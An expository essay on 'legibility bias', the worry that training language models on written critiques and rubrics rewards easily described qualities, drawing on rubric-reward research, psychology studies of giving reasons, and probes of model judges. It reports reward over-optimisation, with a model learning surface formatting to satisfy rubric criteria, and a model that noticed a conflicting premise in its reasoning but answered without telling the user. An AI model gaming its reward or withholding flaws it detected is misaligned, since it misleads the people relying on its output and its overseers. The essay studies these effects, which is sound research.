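# Legibility bias when models learn from natural-language criticism

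## What it means to learn from criticism, and what might be lost

A large language model is a program that produces text. It gets most of its ability from a first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. A second stage shapes how it behaves. The model writes something, a judge (a person or another model) evaluates it, and the training software adjusts the model to make outputs like the better ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

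Judges of a model's output used to give little more than a choice or a number. Many now write a comment on what went wrong or give a verdict on each item of a written checklist. Legibility bias is the suspected tendency of training on such feedback to favour qualities that are easy to put into words over those that are harder to describe. The term is not established, and the tendency may be large, small or confined to certain kinds of work.

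### Five ways to pass on a judgement

Suppose a model has written two openings for the same short story. Call the first one the chair version:

> The house was cold and silent when Marta came back to it. She felt a deep sadness as she looked at her father's empty chair, and she thought of all the evenings they had spent there together.

And the other the milk version:

> Marta had brought milk. She stood in her father's kitchen holding it, and after a while she put it in the fridge, next to the other milk.

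An editor who prefers the milk version could convey that preference through a demonstration, by writing another opening for the model to imitate. A demonstration conveys a lot, including things the editor does without noticing, but it is expensive to produce. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that collecting demonstrations from people does not scale, and that copying a better model does not help a developer whose model is already at the frontier.

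The editor could instead state a preference for milk over chair. This is a holistic judgement, an overall verdict without listed criteria or required reasons, and it amounts to one bit of information. Anything that affected the editor's opinion could influence that bit. However, the policy cannot tell from one bit what the editor liked, so developers collect a great many preferences and train a second model, a reward model, to predict them. According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, reward models tend to rely too heavily on superficial features such as length and formatting.

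A scalar reward is a single number given to an output, such as 3 out of 10 for the chair version and 8 for the milk version. The usual method at this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Preferences and rubrics are therefore often converted into a number before they reach the policy.

A rubric is a list of written, weighted criteria. A judge, called a verifier in this role, checks the output against them one by one. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that the output meets:

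$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Say the editor's rubric has three items: the opening conveys feeling through actions or objects (weight 1.0), it avoids stock description (0.7), and it makes clear where the scene takes place (0.3). The milk version meets all three and scores 1. The chair version meets only the item about place and scores 0.3 out of 2.0, or 0.15. An answer key is the special case where the only criterion is whether the output matches the known answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question. They also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall rating, which leaves some room for holistic judgement.

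Finally, the editor could write a critique, a free-text comment on one output:

> "A deep sadness" names the feeling instead of letting the reader find it, and a cold, silent house is an obvious image. You could build the moment around one ordinary object.

A written criticism can locate an error, name the rule it breaks and suggest a repair. Song and colleagues therefore place text feedback between a bare score and a full demonstration, because it carries more information than a score and takes less effort to produce than a demonstration. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a trade-off in using such feedback: free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, while yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse.

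### Why developers turned to words

A computer can often check work in mathematics and programming by comparing the result with a known answer or by running tests. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call tasks that are hard to check this way "fuzzy", and they include diplomacy and moral philosophy. Writing a short story is also a fuzzy task.

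The standard answer for such tasks was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's preferences. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this early period as one that treated quality as a single indivisible outcome, with scores that gave developers little idea why a model had failed. Written criteria were first used to evaluate models and only later to reward them during training. They appeal partly because people can read them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues for principles that developers can inspect and edit, in place of preferences compressed into an opaque number. Someone who finds that a model has learned to pad its answers can look for the criterion that rewards padding and change it.

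Human annotation also takes money and labour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its models of that name, describes dropping conventional scalar reward models, which need extensive human annotation, for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek instead prepared training data guided by rubrics and used the policy itself as the judge, training it to evaluate as well as to write, with only a small set of human annotations. This makes the wording of the rubrics very important. With so few human judgements, a quality that nobody wrote into the criteria can influence training mainly through the model's own judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a related drawback, that rubrics in general depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

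Another advantage of critiques is that people already produce them in bulk. Users complain to chatbots about their answers, and Song and colleagues also count compiler errors and failed software tests as text feedback.

### A chain of four links

When a critic notices a quality in a piece of work and describes it, the description changes the model. The worry about legibility bias is that repeated training amplifies the qualities critics describe but doesn't reinforce whatever else made the work good.

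Each link can fail separately. An editor on the fortieth manuscript of the day may miss what makes an opening work. Another may feel it but be unable to describe it. Even a well-worded comment may fail to change the policy. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to exchanges in which a model drafts, receives a comment and revises, the revisions improved but the first drafts gained little.

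A failure does not always make the bias worse, though, because criticism that leaves the model unchanged cannot distort it. The model might also learn more than the critic wrote. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, so advice to build the moment around one ordinary object may evoke a whole style of writing, including pauses and flat last lines, that the editor never mentioned. Evidence about what critics leave out is therefore not enough to determine what models fail to learn.

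### When the score keeps rising

Amplification is the link with the most direct experimental support. Developers can rarely measure the quality people want directly, so they train models on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the quality people want falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing, in 2023, that the gap between the two grows predictably as a model is optimised further against a reward model.

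Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a small model on medical questions, using a weaker judge to check the criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by a constant amount, so it cannot explain why the scores diverged. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

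This supports only part of the worry. Both judges graded against the same written criteria, so the falling score reflected a more careful reader's assessment of the qualities those criteria named. The experiment did not measure any other qualities.

Ye and Benton come closer to the editor's case. They trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, using the same small model as the judge. A much stronger model stood in for a human expert and graded the stories from an open-ended prompt. The expert's scores rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. At their peak, they had improved 8% as much as they did when the model was trained on the expert's own scores. Because the expert was also a language model, the result shows disagreement between a weak judge and a strong one, and human readers might have scored the stories differently.

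Not every imperfect proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it gives the wrong number for every output but still ranks them all correctly, so choosing the highest scorer does no harm. The effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors relate to the behaviour that training encourages. After ten thousand repetitions, an editor's comments about ordinary objects might produce a policy that puts groceries in every fictional kitchen and loses whatever else was good about the milk version. They might equally produce openings that are better overall, if writers who think in terms of objects also tend to end their paragraphs well.

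### Unnoticed, tacit, omitted

The editor's critique of the chair version mentions the named feeling, the stock description and the missing object. It leaves out other differences between the two openings, and these omissions have different causes.

The second carton of milk dates the father's death, because milk keeps for only a week or two and nobody has cleared the fridge. Suppose the editor did not notice this. Then the comment omits it because it played no part in the editor's reading.

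The editor noticed that the milk version opens with somebody doing something, while the chair version opens with the temperature, but didn't say so, though it would have taken only one line. Perhaps the difference seemed too obvious, or the editor had other manuscripts to read. This is an omitted quality, one that the critic could easily have named but didn't.

The editor felt the paragraph's effect in its last five words, "next to the other milk". If a colleague asked why, the editor might say "restraint" or "timing". Both answers are true, but they don't help much, because another writer could follow them faithfully and produce a restrained, well-timed paragraph about groceries that has no effect on the reader. A tacit quality is one that judges respond to consistently but can't describe well enough for someone else to apply the description.

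The causes call for different remedies. A longer rubric can restore an omitted quality, though it has drawbacks. If the editor adds "opens with an action", the verifier starts checking for it. But Chen and colleagues describe research in which a list of criteria lets judges ignore everything off the list, and in which each added criterion creates new ways for the criteria to interfere with one another. A longer rubric does not restore a tacit quality, because the editor has no working description to add. If the editor adds "shows restraint", the verifier will reward whatever it interprets as restraint. Signals that do not have to be put into words, such as preferences or demonstrations, are more promising for tacit qualities. For an unnoticed quality, the first thing to try is a different reader.

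The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million, for example, but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes that the slogan could mean either that nobody can ever put such knowledge into words or only that people cannot state all of it at one time. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins deals with this ambiguity by distinguishing kinds of tacit knowledge. Cyclists use somatic (bodily) tacit knowledge to balance. They cannot explain it, but Collins holds that people can in principle spell it out, and Polanyi wrote down a steering formula that a fast enough robot might follow. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates collective tacit knowledge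 in society, not in the individual. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished product is acceptable. Collins sees no prospect, given current knowledge, of making that judgement explicit.

Literary taste looks more like the baker's judgement than the cyclist's balance, because whether a cold, silent house counts as stale depends on what other people have been writing and reading. Even if it were more like balance, a machine that performed the task in some other way would not show whether a critic can supply a usable description, which is what matters for criticism.

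Collins also describes relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or does not realise that the learner needs to hear it. This is very nearly an omitted quality. Collins warns that it looks and feels just like the other kinds until someone spells it out. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Much of what the instructions lacked was relational knowledge that somebody could have written down, but some of it was unknown to everyone. For example, the length of one electrical lead mattered, and builders who copied a working laser got it right without knowing why, so the demonstration conveyed a quality that had gone unnoticed.

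Anyone reading the editor's critique faces the same difficulty, since it mentions neither the opening action nor the last five words, and the reader cannot see how the two omissions differ. One way to tell them apart is to ask the editor for a fuller description, give it to a second reader, and see whether that reader's verdicts now match the editor's. If they do, the editor had only left the quality out. If they do not, the quality may be tacit, or the editor may have described it badly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far written criteria fall short of models trained directly on people's choices. It calls the shortfall a gap and does not claim to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge.

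## How giving reasons changes a person's verdict

Asking the editor for a fuller description takes for granted that the editor's opinion will hold still while the editor writes. Sometimes it doesn't.

Suppose the editor prefers the milk version on first reading but must write down reasons before recording a verdict. The editor can say plenty about the chair version, which sets a mood, makes Marta's feelings clear and gives her a past. The editor can say less about the milk version, which is short and shows a woman putting milk in a fridge. By the end of the list, the chair version may look like the better opening, and the editor may sincerely choose it. If so, writing the critique has changed the holistic judgement, which was supposed to capture whatever the critique left out.

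### How reasons could move a preference

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) proposes that giving reasons can change people's attitudes because they often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, but these may not represent what actually moved them. If the reasons imply a different attitude, people adopt it, at least for a while. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that a few of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject, and end up liking the painting less.

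An editor's verdict can be modelled as a weighted sum, like a rubric score, but with weights the editor has never written down. The hypothesis is that giving reasons changes those weights. In an invented example, the chair version scores 7 for stated mood and 2 for timing, while the milk version scores 3 for mood and 8 for timing. An editor who weights mood at 0.3 and timing at 0.7 gives chair 3.5 and milk 6.5. Mood is easier to write about, so suppose that listing reasons raises its weight to 0.8 and cuts timing to 0.2. Chair now gets 6.0 and milk 4.0, so the editor's preference reverses even though neither opening has changed.

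Giving reasons changes a person's verdict only if the reasons conflict with how the person feels. Someone who likes a painting and says it's because of the nice colours will still like it, even if the colours had nothing to do with it. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to have little effect on how people judge can openers, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones.

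### Five posters

To test the idea, the researchers showed five posters to 43 female undergraduates, one student at a time. Two posters showed paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, that had scored well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had scored much lower: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The other 21, the control group, wrote about their degree subject and career plans. The experimenter threw the lists of reasons into a bin, and then all the students rated the posters.

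The experimenter then surprised each student by telling her she could take one poster home. The posters were in bins, rolled up with the blank side out, and the experimenter left the room. In the control group, 20 of 21 students (95%) took a painting. Among those who had given reasons, 14 of 22 (64%) did.

The reasons students listed may explain why giving reasons changed their verdicts. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Apparently it is easy to find something nice to say about a humorous poster. The attitude implied by a student's reasons correlated closely with her ratings, at 0.93 on average. Since the control students overwhelmingly preferred the paintings, the reasons probably didn't reflect what drives a first impression.

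The students who gave reasons may have chosen badly, or they may have learned from reflection that they liked cats. To find out, a second experimenter telephoned the students, on average 25 days later, and reached 40 of them. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale, the control students averaged 0.26 and the reason-givers −0.26. On the day they chose, the reason-givers had rated their posters as highly as the control students had, so the drop came later. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons faded from memory and the students' usual taste returned.

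The sample is very small. If seven more reason-givers had taken a painting, the two groups would have matched. The evidence about which students regretted which poster is even weaker. If the researchers' explanation is right, the regret should come mainly from students whose reasons led them to a humorous poster. Eight reason-givers took one, and the researchers reached six of them by telephone. Those six were the least satisfied of all (−0.45), but the control group for comparison had only one person. Reason-givers who took a painting were also less satisfied than control students who took a painting (−0.10 against 0.23), which the explanation does not predict. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that these subgroups were also self-selected. The data therefore support the explanation much less well than they support the claim that giving reasons lowered satisfaction overall.

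### Jam, courses and Olympic dives

The poster study followed two experiments that used expert opinion as the standard. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of trained tasters. The correlation was 0.55 for students who rated the jams without explaining themselves and 0.11 for students who first wrote down their reasons.

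In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and "expert opinion" meant the evaluations that other students had given those courses. Some participants analysed their reasons, while others considered every piece of information about every course and rated how much it influenced them. Both groups' choices agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's did, and Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, note that rating everything was more harmful than giving reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggest that a person who inspects every attribute finds some good and some bad in each option, so the options start to look alike. Of the tasks in these experiments, rating every piece of information is the most like filling in a rubric. The problem is that people distinguish less between the options, which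 could happen even if the rubric listed every important quality.

The psychologists Newell and Shanks think people have made too much of the famous jam result. Their objections appear in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded*. Students who had just written that they liked a jam's fruitiness may have felt obliged to rate it accordingly. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they had to rely on blurred memories of the flavours. In an early version of the study, five students explained their reaction to each jam straight after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that five people are too few to settle anything.

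The poster study is less open to both objections. The students could look at the posters while they wrote, so memory was not an obvious problem. They believed nobody would read their reasons, and nobody watched them choose. They may still have privately wanted to be consistent, but if a critic whose verdicts train a model had the same wish, it would distort the data just as much.

Direct replications are hard to find. FORRT, an open-science organisation, keeps an online atlas of replication attempts. Its *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* list has no entry for the jam and course experiments, and its *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* list has none for the posters. Estimates of the effect's size therefore rest on the original samples, though the missing entries are not evidence that the effect fails to replicate.

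*Carryover effects of analytic thought on preference quality* (2008) reports another test of this idea, using Olympic dives. Participants rated eight dives twice, half an hour apart, once with reasons and once without. Giving reasons made their ratings agree less with the Olympic judges' scores, even when they had already rated the same dives without reasons. Decision times and other measures suggested that part of the harm came from a general change in how people decided, not only from skewed reasons. If so, giving critics a better vocabulary would solve only part of the problem. Thorsteinson and Withrow also describe a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who thought about reasons became worse at predicting the winners of basketball games, and game results are harder to dispute than a jam taster's opinion.

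Thorsteinson and Withrow's own experiment found no such harm. They showed 153 students 15 written facts about each of four apartments. Some students then spent four minutes listing reasons, while others rated the apartments at once, thought quietly or did a distracting task. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly. But the best apartment was best because nine of its written facts were good and only three were bad. Everything that mattered was already in words, so students who listed easily stated reasons had no unstated quality to overlook.

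McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made judgements worse on a task that called for intuition and better on one that called for analysis. The effect is probably real for some judgements of taste, but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify expecting a drop as large as the one from 0.55 to 0.11.

### Describing a face

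A related effect, verbal overshadowing, has much stronger replication evidence. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him in a line-up than those who had done an unrelated task.

Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, in *Registered Replication Report* (2014), organised two rounds of replications across many laboratories, with the methods fixed in advance. In the first round, people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. Describing him reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points. In the second, they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the line-up, which reduced correct identifications by 16 points.

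Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, welcomed the result. He noted that describing the robber had increased two kinds of error in the original experiments, picking the wrong man and saying that the robber wasn't there, but only the second kind in the replications. One theory is that describing a face makes people look at it feature by feature, and that this approach carries over into whatever they do next. The effect was larger when the description came just before the line-up, which fits that theory, as does the general change in strategy in the diving study. However, the second round changed both the interval before the description and the interval after it, so it can't show which of them mattered.

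Face memory is only indirect evidence about judging quality. A witness has to remember a face, while an editor can reread the manuscript. A line-up also has a correct answer, and finding it doesn't involve weighing strengths against faults. The extra errors might even mean that describing the robber made witnesses more cautious about choosing anyone, whereas an editor choosing between two openings has to pick one. Verbal overshadowing makes it more believable that putting something into words can disrupt a skill that doesn't depend on words, but it is weak evidence about whether an editor's taste works that way.

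### People who can explain themselves

Training may protect people from the effect. Wilson and colleagues divided the poster students by how many art courses they had taken. Among those with less training, the control group gave the paintings an average rating of 7.39 out of 9, while the reason-givers gave them 5.56. Among those with more training, the averages were 6.25 and 6.50. The loss of satisfaction weeks later was also mostly in the less trained group. The statistics are weak, and training made no detectable difference to which poster students took. But an earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found the same pattern with political attitudes. They argue that a knowledgeable person's beliefs about a subject mostly support the same verdict, so it matters little which ones come to mind.

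Medical diagnosis offers a similar case, with a more objective standard. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes a study in which doctors diagnosed complex cases either immediately or after working through a structured procedure. The procedure raised experts' accuracy by 50% but made novices less accurate. So whether giving written reasons improves a critic's verdict may depend a good deal on the critic's expertise.

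People may also know their own preferences better than the poster study suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's dialogue. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, so they were probably not just inferring their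 preferences from their behaviour.

This is good evidence that people can say how much a quality matters to them once somebody has named it. But the researchers named all nine qualities, so participants only had to judge how much each one mattered, whereas a critic must first think of the qualities. The findings are less encouraging when nobody names them. *The Influence of Contextual Cues in Judgment Formation* reports a test in a realistic setting where cues that people knew and seemed to understand changed their opinions of products, yet they could not identify those cues as an influence.

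Careful questioning may help people give reasons that better match how they actually judge. Newell and Shanks cite a study that used structured interviews to find out how 19 flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of them, the policy they stated in the interview predicted their judgements better than weights calculated from their past decisions. An hour's interview with the editor might produce a much better rubric than forty hurried comments.

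### Formulas against experts

Older research suggests that a few stated criteria can predict outcomes better than an expert's overall verdict. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons between trained professionals' and simple statistical rules' predictions of outcomes such as success in training or reoffending. The rules did as well as the professionals or better in nearly all the comparisons.

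Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that a formula's weights hardly have to be right for it to predict well. An "improper" model is a weighted sum whose weights have not been fitted to the data, and the simplest version puts every measure on a common scale and weights them equally. In one of Dawes's examples, a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the previous college correlated 0.48 with the same faculty ratings. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it. A formula is more consistent than an editor reading the fortieth manuscript of the day because it adds things up the same way every time.

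*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than human experts. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

This is a serious problem for the assumption that a holistic judgement must be richer than a checklist. The experts in these studies could use everything the formula used, plus any impressions they couldn't put into words. If those impressions had been worth much, the experts should have outperformed the formula more often. In most of the studies, whatever the impressions added did not make up for the experts' inconsistency.

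### Criteria with and without a track record

Both literatures can be right, because they concern different parts of the weighted sum. Dawes's formula used measures that people already had good reason to connect with success at university, and kept the weights fixed. The poster students had to think up criteria in a few minutes, and they then gave more weight to whatever they had just written. Stated criteria should therefore do well when somebody has checked them against results and the same criteria apply from case to case, but badly when a person with little training improvises them about something hard to describe.

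*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes a trade-off between the two. Intuitive responses can be biased, while deliberate ones go wrong more often as the analysis gets more complicated. This helps explain why asking for reasons can worsen a person's judgement about jam but improve an expert's diagnosis, especially when the expert has a procedure that keeps the analysis manageable.

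A training rubric has only some of the advantages of Dawes's formula. It adds up its criteria the same way every time, but a rubric that a language model writes afresh for each question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' method, has no record of predicting anything. Neither does one that a teacher writes the night before marking. For a short story, it is not obvious what outcome a rubric should predict, because there is no equivalent of graduation or relapse. Developers could check a rubric against choices that readers made without giving reasons, or call the readers a month later, as Wilson and colleagues did, to ask which story they were still glad to have read. Passing such a test would show only that the rubric can predict the quality of existing stories. Unlike the people whom Meehl's and Dawes's formulas assessed, a policy is trained to score well on the measure used to judge it.

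The order in which developers collect verdicts and comments could also matter. In the poster and jam experiments, people gave their reasons before their ratings. If the editor picks the milk version and then writes the critique, the critique may still be misleading, but it can't change the verdict already recorded. Collecting the verdict first takes almost no extra effort. Many model judges also explain before they score, though whether their scores shift the way people's do is a separate empirical question. In people, the shift seems to wear off. An editor who gave reasons first may prefer the milk version again within a few weeks, but by then the vote for the chair version will be in the training data.

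## What model judges' explanations leave out

Suppose a developer replaces the editor with a language model, and the model picks the chair version for its "rich atmosphere". The model may have registered something in favour of the milk version that its verdict doesn't reflect. Atmosphere may have had little effect on the choice. The explanation may also help or hinder anyone who reads it before comparing the openings. A model judge can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence.

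### Information that never reaches the verdict

A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A judge's verdict appears only at the end, often as a single letter. Researchers can record the activations and, without changing the judge, train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from them which answer people preferred.

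Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes for 50 judges on LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with people's 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the probes agreed with people 84.6% of the time.

The probes might have learned only that the shorter answer wins, since a classifier that sees only length gets about 80% of these pairs right. To check, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. About half of the probes' advantage over chance therefore came from something other than those nine features.

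The gap between probes and verdicts depends heavily on the task. Across eight benchmarks, the probes beat verdicts averaged over both answer orders by about 7 percentage points, but most of that came from two benchmarks on which length strongly predicts the human label. On two other tasks, the judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, and the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because when a judge sees only one answer, a competing answer's length or position can't affect its score. The result mildly favors rubrics, but the comparison was with human rubric scores, so it can't show whether the activations also encoded qualities that the rubrics left out.

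A verdict given as a single letter leaves out nearly everything, including plenty that the judge could easily have said, so the missing information isn't necessarily tacit. In the LLMBar pairs, for example, one answer is correct and the other is only superficially appealing, and "this answer is wrong" is easy to put into words. A probe can't show whether the judge could have described the missing information, because it outputs a number and not a description. Finding out would take the test suggested for the editor, in which a second judge tries to apply the first one's description.

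A probe is trained on human labels, so it may find a pattern in the judge's activations that the judge didn't use to reach its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed that editing activations can change a verdict, but they didn't determine whether the judges used the patterns that the probes found.

### Detecting a flaw and writing it down

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured something closer to legibility bias. They trained OpenAI models to summarise an aspect of a passage, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques of summaries. Each model was trained on all these tasks together, so any information it used to detect a flaw should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

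To compare the two abilities, the researchers had a model write two summaries and then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, people rated how valid and serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less damaging critique. If $D$ is the average quality of the summaries chosen by detection and $C$ the average quality of those chosen by critique, the gap is $D - C$. A positive gap means that the model can tell which summary is worse more reliably than people can from its critiques.

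For summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate". The gap was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and for reading-comprehension questions. It can be negative because a person checks every critique, which gives a model that guesses at flaws some help it doesn't get when detecting them alone.

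The logic puzzle shows that a positive gap need not involve tacit knowledge. The model had to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula held. A complete critique only had to copy out one clause that failed, which is easy to put into words. The model had some ability to detect wrong answers without finding the clause that failed. For the summaries, Saunders and colleagues suggest another mundane possibility, that the model recognised the style of a particular human writer whose summaries tended to have flaws. They also acknowledge that their approach doesn't deal with cases where a model cannot put the problem into words.

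More recent studies have found related gaps in newer models. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested models on problems with faulty premises. One problem gave two conflicting amounts for the material a character used, a quarter of a skein and 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 identified the conflict in its written reasoning, but picked an interpretation and answered without mentioning it to the user. *MMPCBench* (2026) found that 46% of the criticisms in five models' reasoning were missing from their final responses. While reasoning, the models were about equally good at detecting errors, but they differed much more in how many they included in their final responses.

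These flaws were omitted qualities, because the models had described them in their reasoning, where a developer could find them. That makes the newer gaps easier to interpret than the one in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, but less relevant to whether some qualities are hard to put into words.

*DistressBench* (2026) tests how models support people in crisis. Given a criterion, the 22 models could tell a reply that met it from one that didn't in all but 4.1% of cases. But when the researchers gave a model its own account of what its reply had lacked, the new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Either the accounts were poor or the models couldn't act on good ones. Some of the gap may also have arisen because models disagreed with the criterion. In 39.4% of cases where a reply had left out practical resources, the model explicitly defended leaving them out. An outsider could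 mistake that disagreement for an inability to explain the problem.

### Praise for vocabulary

A researcher can test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a verdict by changing the quality it cites and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) did this with literary prose. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, rated texts ranging from Nobel laureates' novels to anonymous forum posts. When it rated a text highly, its reasoning often cited precise vocabulary as a strength.

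Moëll then took five passages, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and damaged one quality at a time. When he damaged the vocabulary in the passage from Morrison's *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful" became "124 was mean". The table shows how many points out of ten the passages lost on average from each kind of damage, over five runs.

| What Moëll changed | Average loss |
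|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure broken up | 2.78 |

On this evidence, vocabulary affected the model's scores far less than its explanations suggested. The explanations were partly right, since their praise also covered craft and voice, and Moëll's changes to sentence structure and voice lowered the scores a good deal. Scores from a second model, QwQ, fell by almost the same amount (0.40) when the vocabulary was simplified.

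Five passages is a very small sample, and one person made all the changes. Replacing some words may not do as much damage as chopping up every sentence, and no human readers rated the versions. If people also thought that "124 was mean" was nearly as good as the original, the model's low sensitivity to vocabulary would be reasonable, though its praise would still be misleading. The model also named the author or work for four of the five literary texts it first rated, so it may have kept giving *Beloved* a high score because it recognized the book.

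If the mismatch is real, it matters to anyone who turns a judge's explanations into training data. A policy that learned from this judge's comments would work on its word choice, even though the judge's scores depended mostly on how sentences fitted together. Word choice is easier to point to, because a critic can quote a single word. That might be why the judge mentions it so often, but Moëll's study didn't test this.

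### Critics that mention everything

Some explanations reveal little about a judgement because they cover so much. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model critiques of 1,227 photographs posted on a Reddit forum for feedback. Each photograph had three critiques by forum members. Nine models that can process images critiqued the same photographs, with instructions to use 50 to 150 words.

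The human critics were more selective than the models. They mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, lighting in 23% and mood in 11%. The models mentioned composition in at least 97% of theirs, lighting in 62% to 93% and mood in 61% to 83%. The human critiques averaged only 54 words, which explains some of the difference. But the models tested with a limit of 30 to 60 words still mentioned composition more than 90% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues counted mentions with a keyword search that probably missed more in the humans' less technical writing, so they treat the gaps as upper bounds.

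An editor who makes only one comment also shows what they thought was most worth mentioning, and that information is lost when a critic mentions everything. If a person mentions composition in 48% of critiques, knowing whether they mentioned it in a particular one provides almost one bit of information. For a model that mentions it in 99%, the figure is 0.08 bits, though its remarks on composition might still be specific and useful.

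The smaller models' remarks often weren't specific. These models went through a stock set of aspects without answering the photographer's question, presented likely flaws as deliberate choices, and stayed positive throughout. The frontier models answered the question and named the defect, though they too covered nearly everything. The researchers also had models write critiques from the post's title and text alone. On a measure of broad topical similarity, these critiques were almost as close to the human critiques as those written with the photograph. Seeing the photograph made more difference for the frontier models.

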